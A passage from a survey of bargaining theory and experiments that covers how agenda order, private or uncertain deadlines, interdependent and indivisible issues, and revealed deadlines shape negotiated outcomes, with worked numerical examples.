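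If the parties exchange nothing until they have agreed on both goods, how easy an issue is to settle no longer determines the order. To the extent that the order matters, the larger issue comes first, because the buyer must make a concession so large that even getting all of the second good would not make up for it, and a small issue has no room for one. When the low-value buyer would signal under either rule, both sides prefer to exchange the goods one by one, which lets the buyer lose less by signaling.

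Busch and Horstmann show that this equilibrium is unique for a large range of the seller's beliefs, given belief restrictions like Rubinstein's. In their paper on discount factors, they show only that a signalling equilibrium exists.

Private valuations give negotiators another reason to separate issues, unrelated to signalling. *All in good time* (2007) points out that one of the issues may offer no gains, and the parties may not both know this. A package could then tie a good deal to a bad one. Separate talks also keep delay on a hard issue from holding up an easy one. These advantages don't always outweigh the lost chance to trade concessions across issues. In laboratory negotiations with private information, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found that beneficial agreements depended critically on being able to bundle issues.

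### Disagreement over the order when nothing is private

Separate talks can also arise when there is nothing to signal. In *Bargaining Frictions, Bargaining Procedures and Implied Costs in Multiple-Issue Bargaining*, Busch and Horstmann (1997) show that if the parties discount the future and carry out agreements as they reach them, they can disagree about whether to bundle the issues, because the procedure affects how much each side loses by holding out.

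For a numerical example using the model in *Endogenous Incomplete Contracts* (Busch and Horstmann, 1999), suppose party 1 values good X twice as much as good Y, party 2 values Y twice as much as X, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Party 1 makes the opening offer, and the parties start bargaining over the second good one round after they settle the first.

| Procedure | Party 1's payoff | Party 2's payoff |
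|---|---|---|
| Package deal | 2.07 | 1.86 |
| X first, then Y | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| Y first, then X | 1.00 | 2.18 |

If X comes first, party 2 is in a hurry to reach Y, the good it really wants. Holding out for a share of X would delay Y, so party 2 lets party 1 have all of X. The parties then split Y almost evenly. If Y comes first, party 1 is in the same weak position. In finite games where the parties negotiate every issue separately but at the same time, neither side can lose from bundling. This result doesn't hold when they negotiate the issues in sequence, because a refusal on the first issue also delays the second.

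*The importance of the agenda in bargaining* likewise identifies which agenda each player prefers when the players disagree about which issue matters more, and finds that the outcome can be inefficient. In the table, only the package procedure gives each party most of what it values, but one party still prefers a different procedure.

Busch and Horstmann let the parties first bargain over the procedure by proposing a probability of using the package. They consider only separate talks that start with X, because X arrives first. In the example, if refusing a proposed procedure delays bargaining by one round and changes nothing else, party 1 can hold out for a lottery with a 20% chance of separate talks. Party 2 accepts because it would gain nothing by waiting a round, even if it then got the package for certain. Separate talks become more likely when delay in bargaining causes larger losses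 or the second good arrives later. As the loss from delay approaches zero, the parties choose the package for certain.

This differs observably from Bac and Raff's explanation. When patience is private information, the recipient learns something about the proposer from an offer on one issue, and a weak proposer doesn't make such an offer. When everything is known, the recipient learns nothing from the offer, and a party makes it because the order in which the issues are settled favours that party.

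### Deadlines that determine the order

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings' 2002 model extends their single-good model, in which deadlines and reservation prices are private, to a buyer and a seller who negotiate the prices of two independent goods. Each side assigns probabilities to two possible values of the other's deadline and two possible values of the other's reservation price for each good. Neither side knows anything about the other's discounting or strategy. The model has no signalling through the agenda.

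Some goods in this model become more valuable with time. A discount factor above 1 means that a party gains from a later agreement, and the factor can differ between goods. The parties start with offers on both goods, but the recipient can accept one price and reject the other. The talks are therefore closer to the simultaneous procedure than to a package deal.

As in the single-good model, the parties can choose only among concession curves. On each curve, a party's price moves from an opening price to a final price, which it reaches by a set time, usually the party's own deadline. In the simplest version, the party has made a fraction (t/T)^(1/β) of its concession by time t, where T is the set time and β controls the curve's shape. Halfway to T, a party with β = 0.1 has made about 0.1% of its concession, and one with β = 10 has made 93%.

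The side with the later deadline again gets the whole surplus, now on both goods. The parties settle a good at the start if both lose by waiting for it, and at the earlier deadline if at least one gains by waiting. These rules determine the order in which they settle the issues, provided their beliefs about each other are accurate enough for their offers to meet.

Fatima and colleagues state that each party's strategy is dominant, which would make the equilibrium unique. This claim depends heavily on the restriction to concession curves. Suppose the earlier deadline is 20 rounds away, and the party with more time loses 10% of a deal's value in each round. If it waited until that deadline for a full concession, the surplus would be worth only 12% of its original value to it. It would rather take half at once if the other party could convincingly hold out for the other half. In the model, however,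 the party with less time gives up everything at the start.

### Why the ranking changed

Fatima and colleagues prove that neither party ever does worse by carrying out each agreement as soon as they reach it than by waiting until they have settled everything. For example, suppose goods X and Y each offer a surplus of 10, the buyer has the later deadline, and the seller's deadline is ten rounds away. Both parties lose 10% per round on X, while the buyer gains 5% per round on Y. They settle X at the start and Y at the seller's deadline.

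| When the goods change hands | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each good when the parties settle it | 26.3 | 0 |
| Both goods at the seller's deadline | 19.8 | 0 |

According to the proof, both sides gain from the earlier exchange of X. But the side with the earlier deadline buys or sells at its reservation price, so its payoff is zero under either rule, and only the other side gains. The equilibrium can also be inefficient. If delaying the exchange of a good hurts the side with the later deadline and benefits the other side, a different price and an earlier date could make both better off.

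Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004) revise the ranking in the longer version, *An agenda based framework for multi-issues negotiation*. They identify conditions under which the two sides prefer the same rule and others under which they disagree.

Their 2006 result in favour of the package deal concerns a different question from the 2002 theorem. The 2002 theorem compares two times for exchanging the goods, with the agreed prices and dates taken as given. The 2006 paper compares ways of negotiating, including ones that let a party trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. The 2002 comparison includes no such trades, because the parties in that model work out their strategy for each good as if the other didn't exist.

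The two models also make different assumptions about time. All the pies in the 2006 model shrink, so delaying any of them wastes value. In the example above, a package would be worth 20 to the buyer if exchanged at the start and 19.8 if exchanged at the seller's deadline, because neither date suits both goods. Exchanging the goods on separate dates gives the buyer 26.3. A contract signed at the start could capture the same gain by specifying a later delivery date for Y, but the 2002 model doesn't allow the parties to agree on a good now and exchange it later than everything else.

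## Interdependent issues

A factory may want a new machine within three weeks so that it can take on a large contract, but only a high-quality machine could do the work. Suppose it values the possible deals like this:

| | Delivery in weeks 1–3 | Delivery in weeks 4–6 | Later delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Moving delivery from week 6 to week 3 is worth 0.7 to the factory if the quality is high and nothing if it is low, so the two issues are interdependent. Weights can't represent these values, because they would give early delivery the same value at any quality. *Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* gives the example of engineers designing a car, who can't just add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine.

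If the factory and the seller settled the date first, the factory wouldn't yet know how much an early date was worth. A package deal avoids this problem, but the best package can be hard to find even when the parties know each other's deadlines and discount factors.

### Uncertain weights and a known deadline

In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima and colleagues extend their analysis to interdependent issues. Both parties know the discount factors and the common deadline, n. Each party's weights are private and come from one of r possible sets with known probabilities. The paper also covers the case where only one party is uncertain.

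The main theorem describes a sequential equilibrium for the package deal. In this equilibrium, the proposer chooses among packages aimed at the different types, as in the model of private deadlines. The parties agree by round 2r − 1 or round n, whichever comes first.

One of the paper's examples has two issues, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5. Party 1 makes the opening offer and gives the issues weights of 1 and 2. Party 2's weights are 5 and 1 with probability 0.9, and 1 and 2 otherwise. In round two, party 2 would take everything, which after discounting is worth 3 to the first type and 1.5 to the second.

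Party 1 can satisfy the first type by conceding 0.6 of issue 1, which leaves party 1 with 2.4. The second type would get only 0.6 from that offer and refuses it, so party 1 gets 2.16 on average. Satisfying both types would leave party 1 with 1.5, because the second type has the same weights as party 1 and party 1 loses a unit for every unit the second type gains. Party 1 therefore screens, making the offer that only the first type accepts, and would do so whenever the first type's probability was above 0.625.

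The authors' earlier result on private deadlines covers only independent issues, so the paper leaves uncertain deadlines with interdependent issues to future work. It also leaves open uncertainty about discount factors for both kinds of issue.

The theorem is doubtful in longer games. It uses the same belief rule as the model of private deadlines, and the flaw that An and colleagues found in such procedures also arises when weights are private. The two-round example avoids this problem because party 2 takes everything in the last round, whatever it believes.

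### Interdependence that adds up to new weights

In Fatima and colleagues' model, a party's payoff from issue c depends on how its share of that issue compares with its share of every other issue. If kₓ is its own weight on issue x, sₓ its share and hₓ a constant that may be positive or negative, the payoff from issue c is

k_c × s_c + the sum over all issues j of h_j(s_c − s_j).

Only the total over all the issues matters to the party. When the payoffs are added up, each share appears multiplied by a fixed number. With m issues, the number for issue c is

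k_c + H − m × h_c,

where H is the sum of all the constants. These numbers are simply new weights. For two issues they are k₁ + h₂ − h₁ and k₂ + h₁ − h₂, so the interdependence moves weight from one issue to the other without changing the total. In the example above, the weights 5 and 1 could come from own weights of 3 and 3 with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, and party 1's best offer would be the same.

An extra unit of issue 1 is then worth the same to a party whatever it gets on issue 2. The issues are therefore independent, even though the paper's notation makes them look interdependent, and the model can't represent the factory's preferences.

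A later result therefore partly fills the gap identified in the paper. Gatti's 2008 algorithm for one private deadline handles several issues with linear utilities, so it applies unchanged to this form of interdependence if the new weights are all positive. An and colleagues' search for pure-strategy equilibria covers one-sided uncertainty about discount factors.

### A pie that a party does not want

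The new weights can be negative. Suppose party 1's own weights are 1 and 3, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. Its new weights are then −1 and 5. The first is negative because a unit of issue 1 is worth 1 to party 1 directly but reduces what it gets from issue 2 by 2. Party 2 has weights of 2 and 1 and no interdependence.

Fatima and colleagues' theorem has the proposer take every pie in the last round, just as with positive weights. If party 1 makes the last offer, it can do better:

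| Party 1's last offer | Party 1's payoff | Party 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take both pies | 4 | 0 |
| Take only issue 2 | 5 | 2 |

Both parties prefer the second offer, so taking everything is neither an equilibrium offer nor Pareto optimal.

The mistake also affects earlier rounds. Suppose party 2 opens, party 1 makes the last offer in round two, the discount factor is 0.5, and each party is certain of the other's weights. According to the theorem, refusing is worth half of 4, or 2, to party 1. Party 2 would then keep issue 1, concede 0.4 of issue 2 and expect 2.6. But refusing is really worth 2.5 to party 1, so party 1 refuses, and party 2 ends up with 1. If party 2 had conceded half of issue 2, party 1 would have accepted and party 2 would have got 2.5.

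Party 2 also can't rely on the usual rule for building a package, which is to concede first on the issue with the lowest ratio of its own weight to the other party's. The ratios here are −2 for issue 1 and 0.2 for issue 2, so party 2 would concede issue 1 first. Both parties would be worse off, because party 2 wants that pie and party 1 doesn't.

Fatima and colleagues state that the method works for both positive and negative weights, but it needs a small repair to handle negative ones. If only one party wants a pie, the proposer should first give it to that party, and use the ratios only for the remaining pies. In the last round, the proposer should choose its best package among those the responder would accept. Each of these is still a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly.

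A different problem arises when both parties dislike a pie that shrinks quickly. Suppose both give the first pie a weight of −3 and the second a weight of 5. After one round, the first pie has shrunk to a tenth of its original size and the second to 99%. Getting all of both pies is worth 2 to either party in round one and 4.65 in round two. If party 2 makes the last offer in round two, no opening offer can match the 4.65 it expects without leaving party 1 worse off than no deal. The parties therefore agree in round two, although with only one possible type on each side, the theorem's limit of 2r − 1 implies agreement in round one.

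This can't happen if all the pies shrink at the same rate, because the own weights are positive and the new weights have the same total. Delay then always destroys something the proposer values.

### Utilities that do not add up

No set of weights can represent the factory's utility, because it is nonlinear. Fatima and colleagues say nonlinear problems of this kind can only be solved approximately. They expect the agreement times to stay the same, but warn that the package may no longer be Pareto optimal and that their conditions for uniqueness may not hold.

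An obvious approximation replaces a nonlinear utility with a linear one, which Fatima and colleagues explored for divisible issues in 2009. It can reduce the proposer's payoff when the proposer uses it to predict whether the other party will accept. Suppose party 2's payoff is the product of its shares on two issues, so it needs some of both. Party 1's weights on the issues are 2 and 1, and party 2 makes the last offer in round two. With a discount factor of 0.5, refusing is worth 0.5 to party 2. Party 1's best offer concedes half of issue 1 and all of issue 2, which leaves party 1 with a payoff of 1.

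Now suppose party 1 approximates the product of the two shares by their average. The product and the average are equal when party 2 gets nothing and when it gets everything. Party 1 concludes that offering all of issue 2 alone would be enough, and expects a payoff of 2. But the product is zero for that offer, so it is worth nothing to party 2. Party 2 refuses and takes everything in round two, leaving party 1 with nothing. If an approximation overvalues the offer, the proposer can therefore lose the whole deal, which is worse than the unnecessary concession it makes when the approximation undervalues the offer.

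Some nonlinear problems have exact solutions. Scafeş and Bădică, in *Computing Equilibria for Constraint-based Negotiation Games with Interdependent Issues*, represent a party's preferences as a list of weighted constraints. Each constraint gives one acceptable interval for every issue, and a party's payoff is the total weight of the constraints that the contract satisfies. The factory has two:

- delivery in weeks 1–3 with high quality, with a weight of 0.7;
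- delivery in weeks 1–6 at any quality, with a weight of 0.3.

A set of constraints is compatible if a single contract can satisfy them all. When each constraint sets one interval per issue, a set is compatible if every pair in it overlaps, because intervals on a line that overlap in pairs all share a common point. Finding a good contract therefore means finding groups of constraints in which every pair overlaps. When the number of issues is fixed, a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time.

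Scafeş and Bădică assume complete information and a common deadline. The last proposer asks for its favourite contracts instead of taking everything, and the responder picks the one it likes best. Suppose the seller puts a weight of 0.7 on having at least until week 3 to deliver and 0.3 on supplying low quality. If the factory makes the last offer, it asks for high quality within three weeks. The seller chooses week 3, so the factory gets 1 and the seller still gets 0.7. If the seller makes the last offer, it gets 1 and the factory gets 0.3.

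Suppose there are two rounds and the factory makes the first offer. Refusing is worth d to the seller. If d is at most 0.7, the parties settle on high quality in week 3. If d is even slightly higher, the factory has to accept low quality, because no contract gives the seller a payoff between 0.7 and 1. The factory's payoff then drops from 1 to 0.3.

In a game this short, uncertainty about the deadline is easy to add:

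- **A common deadline.** Suppose d is 0.9 and the talks end after round one with probability q. Refusing is then worth 0.9(1 − q) to the seller. If q is at least 0.222, the seller accepts the contract for high quality in week 3.
- **A private deadline.** Suppose instead that only the seller knows whether it must leave after round one. If the factory offers high quality in week 3, a seller that must leave accepts, and the other type refuses and gets its favourite contract a round later. The factory does better with this screening offer than with the contract that satisfies both types if the chance of an early deadline is above 4.1%.

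The private deadline causes no difficulty with beliefs because the uninformed party makes the opening offer and the seller's last offer doesn't depend on what the factory believes. This reasoning doesn't extend to longer games, where beliefs could cause difficulty.

### Issues that cannot be divided

Some issues must go to one party in full, such as a task that only one of two agents can carry out. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation*, show that finding the equilibrium package is then NP-hard, even with complete information and payoffs that add up across issues, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The proposer may have to try many combinations because it can't split the last issue to give the responder exactly enough, as it could if the issues were divisible.

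Their example has two issues, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5. Party 1 gives the issues weights of 3 and 1, and party 2 gives them weights of 1 and 5. Refusing party 1's offer is worth 3 to party 2, so party 1 keeps issue 1 and concedes issue 2. This gives party 2 a value of 5, more than it needs to accept. If the issues were divisible, party 1 could concede just 0.6 of issue 2 and get a value of 3.4 instead of 3.

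Fatima and colleagues also give an approximate method whose running time is O(nm/ε²), where ε is the relative error. With 50 issues, ten rounds and an error of 10%, that is 50,000 steps, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible packages. Cutting the error to 1% multiplies the number of steps by 100. When issues become available at different times and the parties don't know their values in advance, the expected gap between the approximate and the best payoff grows no faster than the square root of the number of issues.

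Uncertainty about the other party's discount factor also does more harm when issues are indivisible. In the two-issue example, suppose party 2's discount factor is either 0.8 or 0.85, so that refusing is worth 4.8 or 5.1 to it. If the issues are indivisible, conceding issue 2 satisfies only the less patient type, and party 1 would have to give up everything to satisfy the other. Party 1 therefore always makes the screening offer, and the talks go to round two whenever party 2 is the more patient type. With divisible issues, party 1 could keep 3.04 from a screening offer or 2.7 from a pooling offer, which concedes all of issue 2 and a tenth of issue 1. It would choose the pooling offer, and agree immediately, unless it was more than about 89% sure of facing the less patient type.

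### One frontier in place of many issues

A package deal over any number of interdependent issues can be reduced to a single-issue problem when the issues are divisible and utilities are concave. A party's utility is concave if a package halfway between any two others is worth at least the average of their values to that party. In *Bargaining over multiple issues in finite horizon alternating-offers protocol*, Gatti and Di Giunta (2007) combine backward induction with convex programming, which solves such problems exactly. They assume complete information and show that the parties agree immediately on a Pareto-efficient package. With linear utilities, the running time is polynomial in the number of issues and linear in the deadline.

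The reduction works as follows:

1. Each package gives the two parties a pair of payoffs.
2. For each payoff u that party 1 might get, let f(u) be the most that party 2 can get at the same time. These pairs form the efficient frontier.
3. A proposer never gains by offering a package below the frontier, because another package would give the responder the same and leave the proposer with more.
4. The parties are therefore bargaining over a single number, u. A higher u means a lower f(u), as with shares of a pie.

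When the parties' utilities are concave, the frontier is concave too, because the package halfway between any two packages on it gives each party at least the average of its payoffs from those two. With one pie and linear payoffs, the frontier is the straight line f(u) = 1 − u.

If a private deadline or discount factor affects only the timing of a party's payoff, every type of that party has the same frontier, so results about one pie may carry over to several issues. Fatima and colleagues solved their model of interdependent issues for private weights and left private deadlines and discount factors open. When the weights are private, the reduction to one pie fails because each type has a different frontier and a single number can't describe an offer.

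The game in which a buyer's deadline is either round 2 or round 3 shows what carries over. The buyer proposes in odd-numbered rounds, and the discount factor is 0.9. Scale the payoffs so that getting everything is worth 1 to each party. By waiting, a late buyer can get the equivalent of 0.81 in round one. If the chance of an early buyer is e, and e is high enough that the seller would demand everything in round two, the seller needs 0.9e to accept an opening offer that both types make. Both conditions can hold only if

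e ≤ f(0.81)/0.9.

Above this cut-off, the rest of the argument against pure strategies also works in the cases below:

| What the parties divide | Seller's payoff when the buyer gets 0.81 | Cut-off for e |
|---|---|---|
| One pie | 0.19 | 0.211 |
| Two independent issues, with weights 1 and 2 for the buyer and 2 and 1 for the seller | 0.38 | 0.422 |
| Two interdependent issues, same preferences | 0.19 | 0.211 |
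| Two interdependent issues, opposite preferences | 0.228 | 0.254 |

In the third row, each party's payoff is the square root of the product of its shares. Each wants equal amounts of the two issues, so there is nothing to trade, and the frontier is the same straight line as for one pie. In the fourth row, the buyer's payoff is the product of its first share to the power 2/3 and its second to the power 1/3, and the seller's powers are reversed. The buyer cares more about the first issue and the seller about the second, but each needs some of both, so they can gain less by trading than if the issues were independent.

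Bluffing restores an equilibrium here too. With e = 0.6, an early buyer in the fourth row copies a late one about 9.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% with one pie. This is a solved example of a private deadline with truly interdependent issues, although it has only three rounds and two types.

Results about a common deadline with an uncertain date carry over more directly, because neither party has private information about it. With a constant chance of breakdown and very short rounds, the parties choose the package that maximises the product of their payoffs. In the fourth row, each gets two thirds of the issue it cares about more and one third of the other, for a payoff of 0.529. Fanning's result for fixed demands gives the same package if each obstinate party demands a point on the frontier.

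### Where the frontier stops helping

The reduction doesn't work for Fanning's model if an obstinate party insists on one issue and is flexible about the rest. For example, a union may refuse any raise below 4% but be willing to discuss holidays and pensions. Its demand then leaves open many points on the frontier, and the other side can make concessions without giving in on pay.

Sandholm and Vulkan's waiting game only partly carries over to interdependent issues. Their result is mostly insensitive to the parties' attitudes to risk, and a frontier that curves outwards has the same effect as risk aversion. But the result relies on the party with the earlier deadline getting nothing when it concedes, and when issues are interdependent, one party's favourite package may leave the other with something. In the machine example, the seller gets 0.7 from the factory's favourite contract, so if the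 seller discounts future payoffs, it loses by conceding late.

Suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 1, payoffs lose half their value by time 1, and the factory waits until its deadline. A seller with a deadline of 0.2 would get 0.674 on average by waiting for the first deadline, but 0.7 by accepting the factory's terms at the start.

Utilities that are not concave can create dips in the frontier. In the example where party 1 has weights of 2 and 1 and party 2's payoff is the product of its shares, party 1 gets 3 when party 2 gets nothing, and 1 when party 2 gets 0.5. When party 2 gets 0.25, party 1 gets only 1.59, but a coin toss between the first two packages would give party 1 an average of 2 and party 2 the same 0.25. The product of payoffs may also have several peaks on such a frontier, in which case the argument for a single Nash solution no longer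 works.

With indivisible issues, the frontier is a set of separate points. If the parties can agree to a lottery, they can fill the gaps. In the example with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.85, party 1 could offer issue 2 for certain and a 10% chance of issue 1. This is worth 5.1 to party 2, so both types accept, and party 1 keeps 2.7 on average. Party 1 would then screen only if the chance of the less patient type were above 90%.

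If the issues lose value at different rates, the frontier changes shape from round to round. A program can work backwards from a known deadline, using a new frontier for each round, but formulas that require the game to be the same after every refusal no longer apply.

No published theorem appears to cover interdependent issues, in the stronger sense, when both deadlines are private. The frontier simplifies the offers in that case, but alternating-offer bargaining with two private deadlines is unsolved even for a single pie.

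### An issue that arrives later

The reduction also requires every issue to be available from the start. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) studies two issues, one of which can be settled only later. In its example, an economics department has a candidate for one job now and expects to fill another later. The political economists are keener on the current candidate, and the theorists want to choose the next one. The political economists would like to promise to support the theorists' choice next time, but the promise would not be binding.

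In the model, pie X is available immediately, and pie Y arrives with probability p in each later round. Party 1 values X at 1 and Y at r, where r is at most 1, and party 2 values X at r and Y at 1. A coin toss decides who proposes in each round, and both parties know everything except when Y will arrive. Payoffs add up, so the issues are independent in value and are linked only because a party can use its share of X to bargain for Y.

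Suppose first that the parties must settle all of X or none of it. If they settle X early, they later split Y about evenly, although party 2 values it more. If they wait, each can get most of the pie it prefers.

For example, let d = 0.9, r = 0.5 and p = 0.5. Waiting for Y and then bargaining over both pies is worth 0.792 to each party. If they settle X now, party 1 needs at least 59% of it to do as well, and party 2 needs at least 77%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the parties leave X unsettled until Y arrives, even though neither has private information.

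Working through the equilibrium payoffs, the parties delay if p is above

2r(1 − d)(2 − d + rd)/(d²(1 − r)(1 + r)²).

(Acharya and Ortner print 1 + r² in place of (1 + r)², which doesn't follow from these payoffs and would make delay look rarer.) Since Y takes 1/p rounds to arrive on average, the condition also gives the longest average wait for which the parties would hold up the first issue:

| Value of the less preferred pie (r) | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
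|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 rounds | 234 rounds |
| 0.5 | 5.9 rounds | 73 rounds |
| 0.8 | 1.8 rounds | 22 rounds |

Delay is more likely when the parties are patient, when they expect Y soon, and when they differ more about which pie matters. If they value the pies equally, they never delay. A binding contract on Y would also remove the reason to wait, because party 2 could give up X in return for a promised share of Y.

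If the parties can settle part of X, they either settle all of it immediately or settle some and keep the rest to trade for Y. In the example, they settle about 59% of X in the first round. If party 2 proposes when Y arrives, the other 41% is just enough to win party 1's agreement without conceding any of Y. Settling part of X first raises the average payoffs from 0.792 each to about 0.83 for party 1 and 0.81 for party 2.

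## Experiments on deadlines and unequal discounting

Nearly all the results so far assume that the parties can calculate exactly what refusing an offer is worth and that they care only about their own payoffs. Experiments can test whether people bargain that way, but few vary what bargainers know about each other's deadlines or discount factors. In most experiments, everyone knows when the talks will end and how much delay reduces each side's payoff.

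### Revealing a deadline

Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues that the many negotiators who keep their deadlines secret are making a mistake. According to a summary of the research in the Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases*, negotiators who credibly announce a final deadline tend to do better. The other side concedes sooner, and the talks are less likely to end without a deal. Yet when Moore asked participants to predict how a deadline would affect their negotiations, even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them by forcing them to concede too early.

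In a simple example, a buyer and a seller are dividing $100. Each opens by asking for $90 and lowers its demand at a steady rate, aiming to reach $10 when it expects the talks to end. The talks end after ten minutes, when the buyer has to leave.

- **The seller expects 30 minutes of talks.** The buyer's demand falls by $8 a minute and the seller's by $2.67. They agree after seven and a half minutes, and the buyer gets $30.
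- **The seller knows about the deadline.** Both demands fall by $8 a minute. They agree after five minutes, and each gets $50.

This seems to contradict the theory that an early deadline is a weakness to hide. In Sandholm and Vulkan's waiting equilibrium, the party with the earlier deadline gives up everything. The main difference is that the other party can safely wait in the model, because it can count on a complete surrender at the last moment. In ordinary negotiations, a final deadline ends the talks for both parties, and the one with more time can't be sure that the other will surrender first, so it has its own reason to concede once it knows the date.

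In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, secrecy doesn't help the party with the earlier deadline, which gets nothing whether or not the other party knows that deadline. Secrecy can help when the parties take turns making offers, but only if a buyer with an early deadline makes the same offer as one with a later deadline. A negotiator who hides a deadline but then hurries to meet it loses that advantage.

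The Program on Negotiation's example is the labour dispute that stopped play in the National Basketball Association in 1998. After six months, the team owners announced that they would cancel the season unless the players agreed to a contract by January 7, 1999. The two sides settled on January 6, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. A secret deadline would have put no pressure on the players. But the case doesn't show how much the announcement improved the owners' terms, because the dispute was already costing both sides a lot of money.

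A follow-up experiment by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators gained from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were strong or weak. Gino and Moore appear to have published this study in 2008 as *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*. Researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In 2024, Moore wrote in *Paper #140*, an entry on a website about the origins of the data in Gino's joint papers, that Gino had run this study and collected and analysed the data. The study is therefore weak evidence until someone independently replicates it. Moore wrote the 2004 paper alone, so its results do not depend on Gino's data.

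Negotiators may also misjudge the deadlines they set for others. In *Ultimatum Deadlines*, a proposer decides how long the other party has to answer an offer, without knowing the shortest deadline that party would accept. Suppose that filling a job is worth 100 to an employer and each day of waiting costs it 2. If the employer knows that the candidate needs five days, it should allow five. If the candidate is equally likely to need three, five or seven days, the employer should allow seven, which gives it 86. Allowing five would give it a two-thirds chance of 90, or 60 on average. Uncertainty therefore makes the best deadline longer, unless satisfying the slowest candidates would cost too much. In the experiment, proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short.

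### When neither side knows the date

The most direct recent experiment, *Timely Negotiations* by Olivier Bochet, Manshu Khanna and Simon Siegenthaler, tests a shared deadline whose date is uncertain. They presented it in 2026 at *Who Gets What and Why*, an American Economic Association conference session on bargaining experiments. They expected an uncertain deadline to discourage posturing and so prevent some failures. Instead, negotiations failed more often when the deadline was slightly uncertain than when it was fixed or very uncertain.

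Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2025), in *Bargaining and Deadlines*, registered a further experiment with 384 subjects. A buyer and a seller negotiate a price. The talks end either after exactly 90 seconds or at a random moment in a window that starts at 90 seconds and lasts 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. Half the subjects know each other's valuations and costs, and half bargain over payoffs that shrink slightly as time passes. Each subject plays 20 rounds, with a new partner each time.

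In an earlier experiment with the same task but no discounting, about 25% of pairs that could have gained from trade failed to agree. The new experiment can reliably detect a change of about eight percentage points in that rate, so it could miss smaller effects of discounting.

With these windows, uncertainty only adds time, so a pair that would have agreed after 89 seconds under a fixed deadline can still do so. If a two-second window causes more failures, some bargainers must be gambling on the extra time. At the 90-second mark, waiting one more second loses the deal half the time with a two-second window, but only one time in 16 with a 16-second window. People who treat the two windows alike would therefore fail more often with the short one. This might explain the pattern in *Timely Negotiations*, if the earlier experiment used similar windows.

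Obstinate types alone would not produce the pattern. In Fanning's model without discounting, if both parties demand 0.6 and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, the talks fail 20% of the time, however long the window is.

*Timely Negotiations* also tested ways to reduce failures. Letting bargainers propose a range of acceptable prices helped, because it made their opening positions less aggressive. Messages that promoted equal sharing or warned about the risks of delay did not help. The effects of uncertainty and range offers were similar whether or not the bargainers had private information.

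### Known deadlines

Agreements also bunch at the end of talks when everyone knows the deadline. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial. They also discuss the 1988 experiments of Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, in which pairs bargained without a fixed order of offers and many agreed very close to the deadline. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than the bunching.

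Gneezy and colleagues designed a game in which a deadline should reverse the outcome. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth five cents each, and any agreement must leave each player with at least one token. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Without a deadline, a proposer who cares only about money always raises the offer, so the responder can keep refusing until offered 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, which the responder should accept.

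In the main experiment, 96 people played 25 games each, with a new partner for every game. Another 63 people played a version in which the proposer could give up on one responder and turn to a second. The last two columns below count a failed game as zero:

| Game | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Games with no deal | Proposer's average payoff | Responders' average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
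| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 13% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 20% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.5 | 22% | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.6 | 1% | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.5 | Under 1% | 16.5 | 8.4 |

The deadline shifted the terms of agreement in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. With one responder, it also caused more negotiations to fail, which offset much of the proposer's gain. The one-minute deadline raised the proposer's share of an agreement by 2.8 tokens, but the proposer's average payoff by only 1.1. Adding a second responder helped the proposer more than adding a deadline did, although in theory competition between responders should have made almost no difference.

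Proposers also ended games that, in theory, they should have continued. Without a deadline, they did so after 2% of refusals of 12 tokens and 20% of refusals of 13. A responder could therefore expect 12.7 tokens from refusing 12 in the hope of getting 13, but only 11.3 from refusing 13 in the hope of getting 14. The best strategy was to accept 13, which was also the most common agreement. Because some proposers were willing to end the game rather than agree to an unequal division, responders had a reason to settle for about half.

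Pairs with a three-minute deadline had enough time, but they made their final offers 61 seconds later on average than in games without a deadline, and 76% of their agreements came in the last 20 seconds. With a one-minute deadline, 88% of agreements came in the last ten seconds. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, so the proposers caused the delay.

In *Deadline Effects in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2001), Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky let a proposer make or repeat a demand over several periods. If the pie stays the same size, the extra periods don't change the prediction, because the proposer can always make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gneezy and colleagues report that the extra periods also made little difference to how people divided the money. Gneezy and colleagues' own game produced a larger effect because its deadline gave the proposer a power that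 the proposer otherwise lacked. *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* (2005), by Güth and colleagues, tests how robust the deadline effect is in games with several periods.

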